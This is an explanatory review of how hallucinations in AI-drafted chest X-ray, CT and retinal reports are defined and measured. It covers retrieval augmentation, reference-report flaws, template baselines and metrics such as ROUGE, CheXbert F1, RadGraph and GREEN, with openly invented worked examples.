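# Hallucination and faithfulness in AI-written radiology and retinal reports: how retrieval augmentation and grounding are evaluated

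## How AI drafts imaging reports and what counts as a hallucination

In automated report generation, an AI model drafts the written report that goes with a medical image. Researchers have built such models for chest X-rays, CT scans, retinal photographs and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. The drafts read fluently, but some of their statements, called hallucinations, have no support in the patient's image or record. Two common remedies are retrieval augmentation, which gives the model similar past reports or medical documents as it writes, and grounding, which ties each statement to a region of the image or to a source. To test either remedy, evaluators must decide what a draft's statements have to agree with, and that depends on what reports contain and how models produce them.

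### The parts of a report

A radiology report begins with background on the exam. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Components of a Radiology Report*, a guide for people learning to write these reports, lists the patient's identity, the type of exam and how staff performed it, any earlier exams for comparison, and the clinical indication, which is the symptom or sign that prompted the exam. The findings come next and describe what the radiologist sees. The impression then gives the overall conclusion, as a likely diagnosis or a short list of possible ones, sometimes with advice on follow-up.

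According to the guide, the impression should relate to the clinical indication. The Canadian Association of Radiologists explains in *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) that a well-defined clinical question lets the radiologist narrow the impression to a few likely and relevant possibilities, whereas a vague question can lead to a textbook list.

The clinical question also explains why reports contain so many negative statements. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2024), a public leaderboard for chest X-ray report generators, shows a sample case of a woman in her seventies with nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain. The imaging request reads "Question free air." Free air is gas that has escaped into the abdomen, often through a hole in the stomach or bowel. If there is none, "no free air" may be the most useful sentence in her report, although it describes nothing abnormal. A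 draft that omits it leaves the referring doctor's question unanswered, and including it wrongly could delay an operation.

Retinal reports are organised in the same way but describe different anatomy. An ophthalmologist reading a photograph of the back of the eye describes the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula (the area of sharpest vision), then gives a diagnosis or a grade of severity. An OCT report adds the thickness of the retina and any fluid in or under it. For a patient with diabetes, an important negative finding is "no macular oedema" (no swelling of the macula from leaked fluid).

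Research systems often aim to produce less than a full clinical report. In Huang (2025), *DeepEyeNet*, the model generates a description from a retinal image and keywords. The average score for word overlap with the true description was 0.59 when experts supplied the keywords and 0.44 when a model predicted them. Experts who already knew what the image showed therefore supplied part of the content of the better descriptions.

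### How a model writes a draft

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. An image encoder first turns the X-ray into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its visual content. A connecting network converts those vectors into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model writes the report one word or word fragment at a time, and each choice depends on the image, the instructions and the text so far.

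The 16 models that Zhang and colleagues compared in 2024 show how designs vary around this core. MAIRA-2 accepts the indication, the technique and the comparison exams as well as the images. RGRG locates 29 anatomical regions, selects the ones worth mentioning and writes a sentence for each. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, received only the images and a short instruction to write findings and impressions, with no mention of the clinical question.

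The models learn from pairs of images and reports. Many of the pairs come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 studies at a Boston hospital. (A study is one visit's set of images, with one report.) This training rewards text that resembles what radiologists usually write. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, a paper from US Food and Drug Administration staff, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) explain that language models learn to produce the most likely output, and that likelihood correlates with truth but is not the same thing. This is a bigger problem in medicine than in most fields because rare findings matter so much.

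### Retrieval augmentation, step by step

Retrieval adds a search before the writing begins. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, built a small version for chest X-rays that has all the usual steps. They began with an index of 400 past studies. A model called BioMedCLIP converted each image into an embedding, a vector placed so that images the model treats as similar lie close together, and the index stored each embedding with the radiologist's report. For a new patient, the system then works as follows:

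1. BioMedCLIP embeds the new X-ray in the same way.
2. The system compares the new embedding with the stored ones and picks the closest, in this case the top three. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers kept patients separate, so the search could never return another study of the same person.
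3. The system pastes the three retrieved reports into the prompt, next to the new image and the instruction to write a report.
4. A vision-language model, here the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5, generates the draft.

The retrieved reports may describe findings that are not visible in the new image, and no step checks for this. Two X-rays can have nearly the same embedding because the patients have a similar build and stood in a similar position, even when only one patient has a disease.

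Other systems retrieve medical knowledge instead of patients' reports. *Enhancing LLM Performance with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a database of about 3,600 articles from the journal *RadioGraphics*. The system converts a question into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors and adds them to the prompt. The added text significantly improved the performance of two of five language models on multiple-choice radiology questions and had little or no effect on the other three. The questions tested general knowledge, so the result gives little indication of whether the method would make a patient's report more accurate.

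The two kinds of retrieved text can also lead a model to make different errors. A journal article may explain what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, but it doesn't describe the patient, and a model can misapply it. A past report consists almost entirely of statements about another patient, so if the model copies a sentence from it, the draft may attribute that person's disease to the current patient.

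### A worked example

The following case is invented. A radiologist has written this report on a chest X-ray:

> Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax.

A model with retrieval drafts this one for the same X-ray:

> Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. Right lower lobe pneumonia. No pneumothorax.

One of the reports that the search returned, written about a different patient, mentions right lower lobe pneumonia.

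A pleural effusion is fluid in the narrow space between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax is air in the same space, which can make the lung collapse. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Pneumonia is an infection of the lung. The right lower lobe is the lowest of the right lung's three sections. Left and right refer to the patient's own sides.

The radiologist's report serves as the reference report, the standard for scoring the draft. The main terms apply to the example like this:

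| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A statement in the draft that the patient's image and record do not support | The pneumonia, if the patient has none |
| Unsupported finding | A finding in the draft that is absent from whatever an evaluator checks it against | The pneumonia and the right effusion, checked against the reference report |
| Omission | A finding in the reference report that the draft leaves out | The left effusion |
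| Faithfulness | Agreement of a statement with a named source: the image, the reference report or the retrieved text | The pneumonia is faithful to the retrieved report and not to the reference report |
| Clinical correctness | Whether the report is true of the patient and would lead to the right care | The draft fails if a doctor prescribes antibiotics for an infection that the patient does not have |

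The effusion appears twice in the table because the model put it on the wrong side. An evaluator could count that as one location error, or as an unsupported finding plus an omission.

### Faithful and false, true and missing

Calling a draft faithful means little without naming the source it is faithful to. If a draft copied pneumonia from a retrieved report about another patient, an evaluator who checked it only against the retrieved text would count the finding as well supported. Idoko and colleagues found a real case of this. The reference report for one imaging study listed no disease, and neither did the draft that the model wrote from the image alone. When the model also received retrieved reports, its draft included a lung lesion that appeared only in those reports. They call this a retrieval-induced hallucination, which they define as a finding that appears in the draft and in at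 least one retrieved report but not in the reference report.

That definition is easy to apply because it only compares texts, but errors in the reference report can make its results wrong. Suppose a second radiologist looks at the X-ray in the invented example and sees a faint shadow at the base of the right lung, which the first radiologist missed or thought too minor to mention. Suppose the patient also has a fever and a cough. The draft's statement about pneumonia is now probably true, but it still counts as a hallucination under the definition because the draft, the reference report and the retrieved report haven't changed.

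Telling the two situations apart requires checking the image and, when the image is not enough, the patient's record. A shadow on an X-ray can come from infection, fluid or a partly collapsed lung, and doctors often need symptoms and laboratory tests to decide between them. "Unsupported finding" is therefore a safer name than "hallucination" for what a comparison with a reference report detects, though it can serve as a measurable stand-in for one.

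Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, replaces "hallucination" with "automated report-label discordance" because the new term describes what the pilot study measured. The paper audits that pilot, Kozłowski's own comparison of five model families on 30 chest X-ray studies, and withdraws its performance claims. The pilot used software to extract disease labels from the model's and the radiologist's texts and compare them. A mismatch could mean that the model was wrong, that the radiologist had left out a visible finding, or that the software had missed an unfamiliar phrase.

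### Where the word came from

Around 2000, computer vision researchers used "hallucination" approvingly, for methods that added plausible detail to blurry pictures of faces. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gave the word its critical sense in image captioning. In one example, a model's caption for a photograph of a woman on a cell phone said she was sitting on a bench, but there was no bench in the picture. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while another model's caption without the bench scored 0.54. On the main test set, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, depending on the model.

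Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledged that missing an important object is also a failure, but they set it aside because captions are summaries and people do not expect them to mention everything. Radiology adopted the term "hallucination" too, but omissions cannot be set aside for the same reason in radiology reports, because a report that leaves out a pneumothorax could lead to a patient's death.

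*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divided caption errors into intrinsic ones, which the image contradicts, and extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from the image. The right-sided effusion in the invented example is intrinsic, assuming the radiologist had the side correct. Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, addressed an error closer to the extrinsic kind, in which models compared the X-ray with earlier exams that did not exist. The models had learned to do this from real reports, in which radiologists constantly refer to earlier exams, so Ramesh removed such references from the training reports and retrained a model on the edited reports.

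Meanwhile, researchers who use AI to reconstruct scans from incomplete measurements had adopted the word "hallucination" for false structures in the image itself. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* reports that the organisers of a reconstruction contest found hallucinations in many of the best-performing models. Some of these hallucinations turned abnormal structures into seemingly normal ones. A lesion can therefore be missing from a reconstructed image because the model generated false healthy tissue in its place.

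These mixed origins help explain why the field still has no agreed definition. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) notes that some researchers count erased lesions as hallucinations, but it recommends limiting the term to false abnormalities or artifacts that look realistic. Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as any plausible error, whether or not it affects care. Plausible errors are dangerous because they are harder to catch than obvious ones, but a count of them depends on the reader, since an error that convinces a patient may not convince a specialist. RSNA (2026) reports on a proposed taxonomy that sorts errors by cause, separating unsound reasoning from irrelevant or misleading inputs. A pneumonia copied from another patient's report would fall under misleading inputs.

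Whether omissions count as hallucinations is the disagreement that most affects published numbers. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) defines a hallucination as coherent output without support in the image or the clinical context. This definition seems to exclude anything the model failed to write, yet the paper lists missed findings among its examples. *HalluCXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, explicitly counts omissions. Of its 44,888 hallucinations, 50.3% are fabrications and 30.2% are omissions. Excluding omissions would reduce the total to 31,346 and raise the share of fabrications to 72%.

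The choice of definition can also change which model looks safest. Among the five models that *HalluCXR* analysed in detail, BiomedCLIP produced the fewest fabrications, but omissions made up 57.6% of its errors, the highest share of the five. A model can avoid inventing findings by reporting few of them, and it would then score well on a count of hallucinations in the narrow sense.

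## Choosing the test cases, the reference and the baseline

The number of errors a model makes also depends on whose scans it has to describe. Most published results come from a few public collections that pair images with the reports radiologists wrote during routine care:

| Collection | Exam | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients | One Boston hospital |
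| IU-Xray | Chest X-ray | 3,955 reports with 7,470 images | Two hospital systems in Indiana |
| CheXpert Plus | Chest X-ray | 187,711 studies of 64,725 patients | Stanford |
| CT-RATE | Chest CT | 25,692 scans of 21,304 patients | One centre |
| Merlin | Abdominal CT | 25,494 scans with reports | One academic medical centre |

### Why scores from different collections don't compare

The collections contain very different patients. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) covers everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. It includes all the chest X-rays they had at the hospital in those years, so many of its patients were ill enough to need several. Most IU-Xray studies, by contrast, are normal. In the abdominal collection from *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 37% of patients came from hospital wards and 35% from emergency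 services.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference. Its software uses a language model to match the findings in a draft with those in the reference report, and counts the clinically significant errors. IU-Xray references contain 0.65 significant findings per report on average, half of which are negative statements that matter to the patient's care. MIMIC-CXR references contain 2.9. A model that wrote nothing would therefore make about 0.65 significant errors per report on IU-Xray and 2.9 on MIMIC-CXR. CheXagent-2 3B, a chest X-ray model, makes 0.47 on IU-Xray and 2.08 on MIMIC-CXR. It ranks first of the ten models tested on MIMIC-CXR but only fifth on IU-Xray, even though it makes far fewer errors per report there.

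Two papers reporting results on MIMIC-CXR may not have used the same cases either. The official test set has 3,269 studies. Zhang and colleagues used 2,347 of them for their leaderboard, while *CCS* (2026), a paper on choosing the best of several drafts, kept the 2,461 that had a frontal view and a findings section. CheXpert Plus can lose a much larger share of its cases. According to *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), only a quarter of the dataset's reports have a findings section, and an evaluator who needs one can use only 62 of the 200 validation studies. Because there are so few cases, Corbière and colleagues treat differences of a few tenths of an error as noise.

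### When the reference is silent or wrong

Radiologists don't list every disease that a patient doesn't have. In CheXpert Plus, 79% of the X-rays have reports that never mention an enlarged heart, and only 5% have reports that rule one out. Evaluators have to decide how to treat unmentioned findings, and they usually count them as absent. RadMatch does the same, so it counts an error when a draft mentions an abnormality that the reference doesn't, but it does not penalise extra normal statements.

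Chambon and colleagues showed how much this assumption can distort results. They used software to extract 14 labels, mostly diseases, from the impressions of reports, counting unmentioned diseases as absent. They compared the labels with radiologists' judgments using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses. The software scored 0.93 against radiologists who had read only the reports, but 0.34 against radiologists who had looked only at the images. Labels extracted from the findings sections scored 0.44 against the radiologists who had looked only at the images.

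The image comparison used only 154 cases, and the radiologists who judged the images lacked the patient's history, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the software clearly interpreted the impressions correctly, so most of the gap is between what the reports state and what other radiologists see in the images.

Some findings are probably absent from the reference report because the radiologist who wrote it missed them or thought them too minor to write down. Blankemeier and colleagues cite evidence that signs of early disease on abdominal CT routinely go unreported. A model that detected one of these unreported signs would score lower than an otherwise identical model that missed it. Another problem is that an AI model wrote the references in some retinal test sets.

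### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Reference reports also contain the comparisons with earlier exams that Ramesh removed from training data. Johnson and colleagues describe workstations that show radiologists the earlier images beside the current one, whereas most report generators receive only the current image. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained without the earlier images can't determine whether an effusion is "unchanged" but copies the word anyway.

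In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the generated reports referred to an earlier exam that the model had no information about. Retrieval does not solve this problem, because a sentence retrieved from another patient's report can refer to that patient's earlier exam. Ramesh found the same error in CXR-RePaiR, which assembles its reports from retrieved text.

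The simplest remedy is to delete every sentence that contains a comparison. In the study that produced the 43.0% figure, doing this to the training reports and retraining the model reduced invented comparisons by 99.8%, but also lowered the F1 score for diseases by 4.0%. One likely reason is that many of these sentences also describe current findings. For example, deleting "The left effusion has grown and is now moderate" removes the mention of a moderate effusion along with the comparison.

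*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes a more careful method. GPT-4 classifies each line of a report as containing no comparison, only a comparison, or both a comparison and a current finding. It rewrites the mixed lines to keep only the current finding, so the sentence above would become "Moderate left effusion." Radiologists helped prepare examples for 37 terms that often signal a comparison. RA-RRG, a retrieval system, also removes comparison phrases.

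Evaluators can clean the reference reports in a test set in the same way. CXR-PRO is a ready-made version of MIMIC-CXR without references to earlier exams. It contains only the impressions, according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*. Cleaning makes the test fairer to a model that receives only one image, but it also removes information doctors need, such as whether a nodule has grown. Evaluators can instead give the model the earlier scan and test whether it compares the two scans correctly.

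If evaluators do neither, they penalise models for not reporting changes they could not detect. RadMatch counts it as an error when a draft leaves out that a finding is new or worsening, although none of the models in its tests received an earlier scan. For CT, Corbière and colleagues found that forgiving these errors lowered a model's error count by at most 0.11 per report.

### Patients who appear more than once

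Two X-rays of the same person tend to look alike, and so do their reports. If one is in the training data and the other in the test set, the model may do well because it has already learned that this patient has a pacemaker and a scarred left lung. Datasets therefore need to be split by patient, with all of a person's images and reports in the same subset. *Improving Chest X-Ray Report Generation by Leveraging Warm Starting* (2022) notes that each patient appears in only one subset in the common splits of MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray. The *CT-RATE* dataset page describes a similar division, with 20,000 patients for training and 1,304 for validation.

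Training and test data can still overlap when researchers combine collections. Two versions of a CT model called HoloCT had trained on 315 of the 399 abdominal studies in AMOS-MM, which Corbière and colleagues later used as a test set. The smaller version may have gained a little from the overlap. Compared with a fixed baseline report, it made 1.08 more significant errors per report on the whole set and 1.16 more on the 84 studies it had never seen. Its own average was lower on the unseen studies, at 3.39 errors per report against 3.49 on the whole set, but those studies were also slightly easier.

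When a system uses retrieval, the evaluator also has to remove all of the patient's other studies from the retrieval collection, as Idoko and colleagues did, or report results with and without those studies separately. Otherwise, a search for the most similar X-ray will often find an earlier X-ray of the same patient, if the collection has one, and its report may already describe most of what the new report should contain. That can be useful in a hospital, where the old report is part of the patient's record, but in a test it lets the system copy the patient's own history and appear to be good at learning from other patients' cases.

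Repeat patients also make a test set smaller than it looks. The 3,269 studies in the official MIMIC-CXR test set come from only 293 people, as Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, report. That is about 11 studies each. If a model misreads one patient's unusual anatomy, it may repeat the mistake 11 times. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

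effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of studies, m is the number per patient and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same patient's studies. The formula assumes that every patient has the same number of studies. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,269 studies are worth about 1,620 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 540. (Both values of ρ are illustrative.)

Retinal photographs have the same problem because diabetes usually damages both retinas. Photographs of both eyes from 100 patients therefore provide less information than photographs of one eye from 200. Evaluators can keep one exam per patient, as *RTEX*, a study of automated X-ray reporting, did with MIMIC-CXR, or keep all the exams and calculate the margin of error by resampling patients instead of images.

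### A report written without looking at the image

Even with a clean test set, an error count is hard to interpret without a baseline. Corbière and colleagues compare each model with a normal template, a fixed report describing a healthy patient, which they assign to everyone in the test set. The template is "image-blind" because nothing in it depends on the scan. For MIMIC-CXR, they used the most common exact wording of the findings section in the normal training reports. Radiologists had used that wording 1,136 times.

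The template resembles the standard text that a radiologist would otherwise start from and edit. It omits almost every disease but never includes one that is absent. A model can therefore beat the template only if the significant findings it reports correctly outnumber those it adds without support.

Corbière and colleagues tested 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models. For each collection, the table shows significant errors per report for the template and the best model. One of the collections, CTRG-Chest, contains chest CTs with machine-translated reports.

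| Collection | Studies | Template | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 590 | 0.38 | 0.37 (MAIRA-2) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2,347 | 2.53 | 2.08 (CheXagent-2 3B) |
| CheXpert Plus | 62 | 2.98 | 2.19 (MAIRA-2) |
| CT-RATE | 1,549 | 2.11 | 1.67 (NV-Reason-CT) |
| CTRG-Chest | 362 | 2.39 | 2.63 (CT-CHAT) |
| AMOS-MM | 399 | 2.41 | 2.79 (NV-Reason-CT) |
| Merlin | 5,125 | 5.34 | 5.38 (nnFoundationViT) |

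Three chest X-ray models clearly beat the template on MIMIC-CXR and three did on CheXpert Plus, but none did on IU-Xray, where the template made few errors. The confidence intervals were calculated by resampling imaging studies rather than patients, so they are probably too narrow on MIMIC-CXR. CheXagent-2 made 0.46 fewer errors than the template on that dataset (95% interval 0.40 to 0.52), and the interval would still exclude zero if it were several times wider.

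The CT results are much worse. Of 41 runs, each testing one model on one collection, 38 produced significantly more errors than the template, by up to 3.2 per report. Two runs, both on CT-RATE, did better than the template, and one matched it.

The CT models lose mainly because they add claims that the reference doesn't support, and some of these claims seem to have little to do with the scan. The Merlin model reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 84% of the test studies from the collection of the same name, and in 86% of those whose reference describes a prostate. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, in 57% of the CT-RATE studies whose reference mentions it and in 49% of the others. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) found that CT-CHAT gave the same entirely normal report for 28.9% of 1,564 chest CTs, so in many cases it was already acting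 as a template.

### Could imperfect references explain the result?

Some of the unsupported claims may be true findings that the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues therefore calculated how many claims they would have to excuse before the most favourable model on each collection tied with the template. On AMOS-MM, NV-Reason-CT misses or contradicts 2.24 significant findings per report and adds 0.55 unsupported ones, while the template's total is 2.41. If w is the share of unsupported claims that still count as errors, the two tie when

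2.24 + 0.55w = 2.41, so w ≈ 0.31

69% of the model's unsupported claims would have to be excused. The figure is 43% on CTRG-Chest and only 3% on Merlin, where the best model was already level with the template. Not counting missed comparisons with earlier scans as errors would also put the best Merlin model ahead.

The required shares fall by about half if the excused claims are true findings, because the template would then have missed those findings. On AMOS-MM, about 35% of the claims would need to be true. That share is high, but the poor match between reports and images in CheXpert Plus makes it hard to rule out for the best models. It is much less plausible for the others. Even if only half of the unsupported claims counted as errors, just 7 of the 41 CT runs would beat the template. Another 7 would lose even if every claim were excused, because they miss at least as much as the template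 does. The radiologists who audited RadMatch's decisions compared the two reports without the scans, so they couldn't tell how many of the unsupported claims were true.

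## Scoring a draft against a reference report

The error counts in the previous section come from one program, and another program could give the same drafts very different scores. The oldest scoring methods count the words a draft shares with the reference report. Later methods compare disease labels or networks of medical terms, and the newest use an LLM judge, a language model that lists or counts the errors.

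The invented example from the first section shows how they differ. The reference report reads "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." The draft puts the effusion on the right and adds a right lower lobe pneumonia.

### Shared words: BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

BLEU comes from research on machine translation. It measures how many of the draft's word sequences also occur in the reference:

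BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of the draft's single words that appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. BP is a penalty for drafts shorter than the reference.

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has L words, then

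ROUGE-L = 2L / (words in the draft + words in the reference)

The example draft has 12 words and the reference has 8. They share 7 words in the same order, so ROUGE-L is (2 × 7)/(12 + 8) = 0.70. Correcting the side of the effusion would raise the score only to 0.80.

The next table shows how four simpler drafts score against the same reference when punctuation and capitalization are ignored. Two drafts are correct and two contain a serious error.

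| Draft | Correct? | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. Pneumothorax. | No, invents a pneumothorax | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax. | No, wrong side | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Slight cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax. | Yes | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Trace pleural fluid on the left. Heart slightly enlarged. No pneumothorax. | Yes | 0.32 | 0 |

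The most dangerous draft scores highest because it differs from the reference only by a missing "no". Writing "slight" for "mild" lowers BLEU-4 more than writing "right" for "left", because "mild" is nearer the middle of the report and so belongs to more four-word sequences. A single wrong word lowers the score even less in reports of realistic length. Writing "right" for "left" in a 60-word report leaves ROUGE-L at 0.98.

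BERTScore compares words by meaning, using a language model to turn each word into an embedding that depends on the words around it. It pairs each word in the draft with the most similar word in the reference, measured by cosine similarity, and averages the similarities to get precision. Matching each reference word to the draft in the same way gives recall, and the final score balances the two. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung," which could score well on BERTScore despite a low BLEU score. But words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings. "Left" and "right" appear in almost the same contexts, so swapping them is likely to lower the score only slightly.

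In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how metrics handle negation by scoring two candidates against the reference "pleural effusion present." One candidate said the effusion "is present" and the other said it was "not present." BLEU gave both 0.75 and ROUGE-L gave both 0.57. BERTScore separated them only slightly, at 0.85 and 0.75.

The ROUGE-L result also shows how much these scores depend on the software. The texts share three words in order, which should give 6/7, or 0.86. The published 0.57 is 4/7, which results if the program treats "present." with a full stop as a different word from "present". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe similar problems with BERTScore in *RadEval*, a toolkit that collects many of these metrics. Earlier studies used different language models and different numbers of their layers, and only some rescaled the results. BERTScores from different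 papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Disease labels: CheXbert F1

CheXbert is a language model that reads a chest X-ray report and fills in 14 labels, such as cardiomegaly, pneumonia and pleural effusion. An evaluator runs it on the draft and the reference and compares the positive labels:

precision = correct labels / all labels in the draft
recall = correct labels / all labels in the reference
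F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The example reference has two positive labels, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. The draft has both plus pneumonia, so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. Putting the effusion on the wrong side doesn't lower the score, because CheXbert uses the same label for a pleural effusion on either side. Severity has no effect either, so a draft that called the effusion "large" would also score 0.8.

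Many papers report a version with only five labels, which the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists as atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. Pneumonia is not among them, so the example draft would have a five-label F1 of 1.0 even though it reports a nonexistent infection and puts the effusion on the wrong side.

Published scores also pool the labels from a whole test set. One reason is that a report on a healthy patient has no positive disease labels, so its recall can't be calculated. There are two common ways to pool. A micro average adds up the correct, false and missed labels across all diseases and calculates a single F1. A macro average calculates an F1 for each disease and takes the mean, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

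Suppose the test set has one more patient, whose reference mentions only a pneumothorax, and the draft for that patient has no positive labels. There are now two correct labels, one false label and one missed label, so the micro F1 is 0.67. Effusion and cardiomegaly each have an F1 of 1, while pneumonia and pneumothorax each have 0, so the macro F1 over these four diseases is 0.5.

The choice makes a large difference in practice. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, report four CheXbert scores for the same drafts on MIMIC-CXR:

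| | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 labels | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 |

"CheXbert F1" without further detail could refer to any of these. Bannur and colleagues also count uncertain labels as negative, so a draft with the phrase "possible pneumonia" gets no pneumonia label. The score could therefore miss an invented finding if the draft hedges it.

CheXbert handles negation. If the draft said "pneumothorax" instead of "no pneumothorax", CheXbert would give it a false positive label. But because F1 counts only positive labels, leaving out "no pneumothorax" doesn't lower the score, even if the referring doctor had asked about pneumothorax.

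The other limit is that the score doesn't change if a draft invents a finding that none of the 14 labels covers. SRR-BERT, a later labeller that Xu and colleagues include in their toolkit, has 55 labels, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Medical terms and their relations: RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ

For RadGraph F1, a trained model converts each report into a graph, so the metric doesn't need a fixed list of diseases. The nodes are medical terms, such as "effusion" and "pleural". Each node has a type, which for an observation includes whether it is present, absent or uncertain. The edges are relations between the terms. For example, "small" modifies "effusion", which is located at "pleural".

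The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the calculation:

1. The model builds one graph for the draft and one for the reference.
2. The program counts the nodes that have the same text and type in both graphs.
3. It counts the edges that have the same start, end and type.
4. It calculates an F1 for the nodes and another for the edges. The average of the two is the score for that pair of reports.

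The test-set score is the average over all pairs, so there is no pooling of the kind that CheXbert needs.

A plausible graph for the example reference has seven nodes and four edges. The draft's graph has eleven nodes and seven edges, and six of those nodes and three of those edges match the reference. The node F1 is 2 × 6 / (7 + 11) = 0.67, the edge F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 7) = 0.55, and the RadGraph F1 is their average, 0.61. If the draft had put the effusion on the correct side, the score would be 0.75. The wrong side lowers the score, but it counts as only one unmatched node and one unmatched edge. Writing "slight" for "mild" would lower it in the same way, because nodes must match word for word.

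In Ostmeier and colleagues' negation test, RadGraph F1 fell from 1.0 to 0.5 when "is present" became "not present". A likely reason is that "pleural" still matched while "effusion" changed from present to absent. The drop was clearer than BERTScore's, but a report that wrongly listed the patient's only abnormality as absent still scored 0.5.

The extraction model also makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, an evaluation of another chest X-ray model, gives the extractor's own F1 as about 0.73 to 0.82 and concludes that even a perfectly faithful draft would score well below 1. This is true of drafts worded differently from the reference, but an exact copy would still score 1 because the extractor would make the same mistakes on both texts. The score a faithful draft can reach therefore depends partly on how closely the model imitates the radiologist's phrasing. Published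 systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49.

This metric also has several versions, which differ in what counts as a match. Xu and colleagues report three, which gave scores of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.17 for the findings that CheXagent wrote on MIMIC-CXR.

RadCliQ combines four of these measures: BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the similarity of the two reports' CheXbert embeddings. Its developers had radiologists count the errors in a set of drafts and fitted a linear model to predict the counts:

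predicted errors = b₀ + b₁ × BLEU + b₂ × BERTScore + b₃ × CheXbert similarity + b₄ × RadGraph F1

The fitting sets the values of b. A lower score is better in this original form, though some papers use a version in which higher is better. Combining four components can compensate for a weakness in one, but it can't add information that all four lack. BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 register a wrong side only as a small change in wording, so RadCliQ can't give it the weight a doctor would. The output is also a single number, so the user can't tell from it whether the draft invented or omitted a finding.

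### Counting errors with a language model: GREEN and VERT

GREEN gives the draft and the reference to a language model and asks for a list of errors. There are six categories:

- a finding that is only in the draft
- a finding that is only in the reference
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier exam that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that the reference does make

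The model sorts the errors in each category into clinically significant and insignificant ones. It also lists the matched findings, those that the two reports agree on. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

In the example, the cardiomegaly and the absence of a pneumothorax match the reference. The invented pneumonia and the wrong side are significant errors, so the GREEN score is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Insignificant errors don't affect the score, and a draft with no matched findings gets 0.

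The score depends on how the judge counts the effusion. If the judge lists it as a matched finding with a location error, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. If the judge counts two errors, a missing left effusion and an invented right one, the score is 2/5 = 0.4.

Statements about normal anatomy can also raise a draft's score without removing any errors. If both reports contained the same five additional statements about normal anatomy, the draft would still have two errors, but its score would rise from 0.5 to 7/9, or about 0.78. This makes it hard to compare scores between detailed and brief reports.

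Ostmeier and colleagues wanted a scoring model that hospitals could run on their own computers, without sending patient reports elsewhere. They had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained smaller models to reproduce its annotations. A report-generation model wrote the drafts for only a fifth of the pairs. The researchers made the rest by pairing reports at random, pairing similar reports, removing and shuffling sentences, or changing details such as the size or location of a finding.

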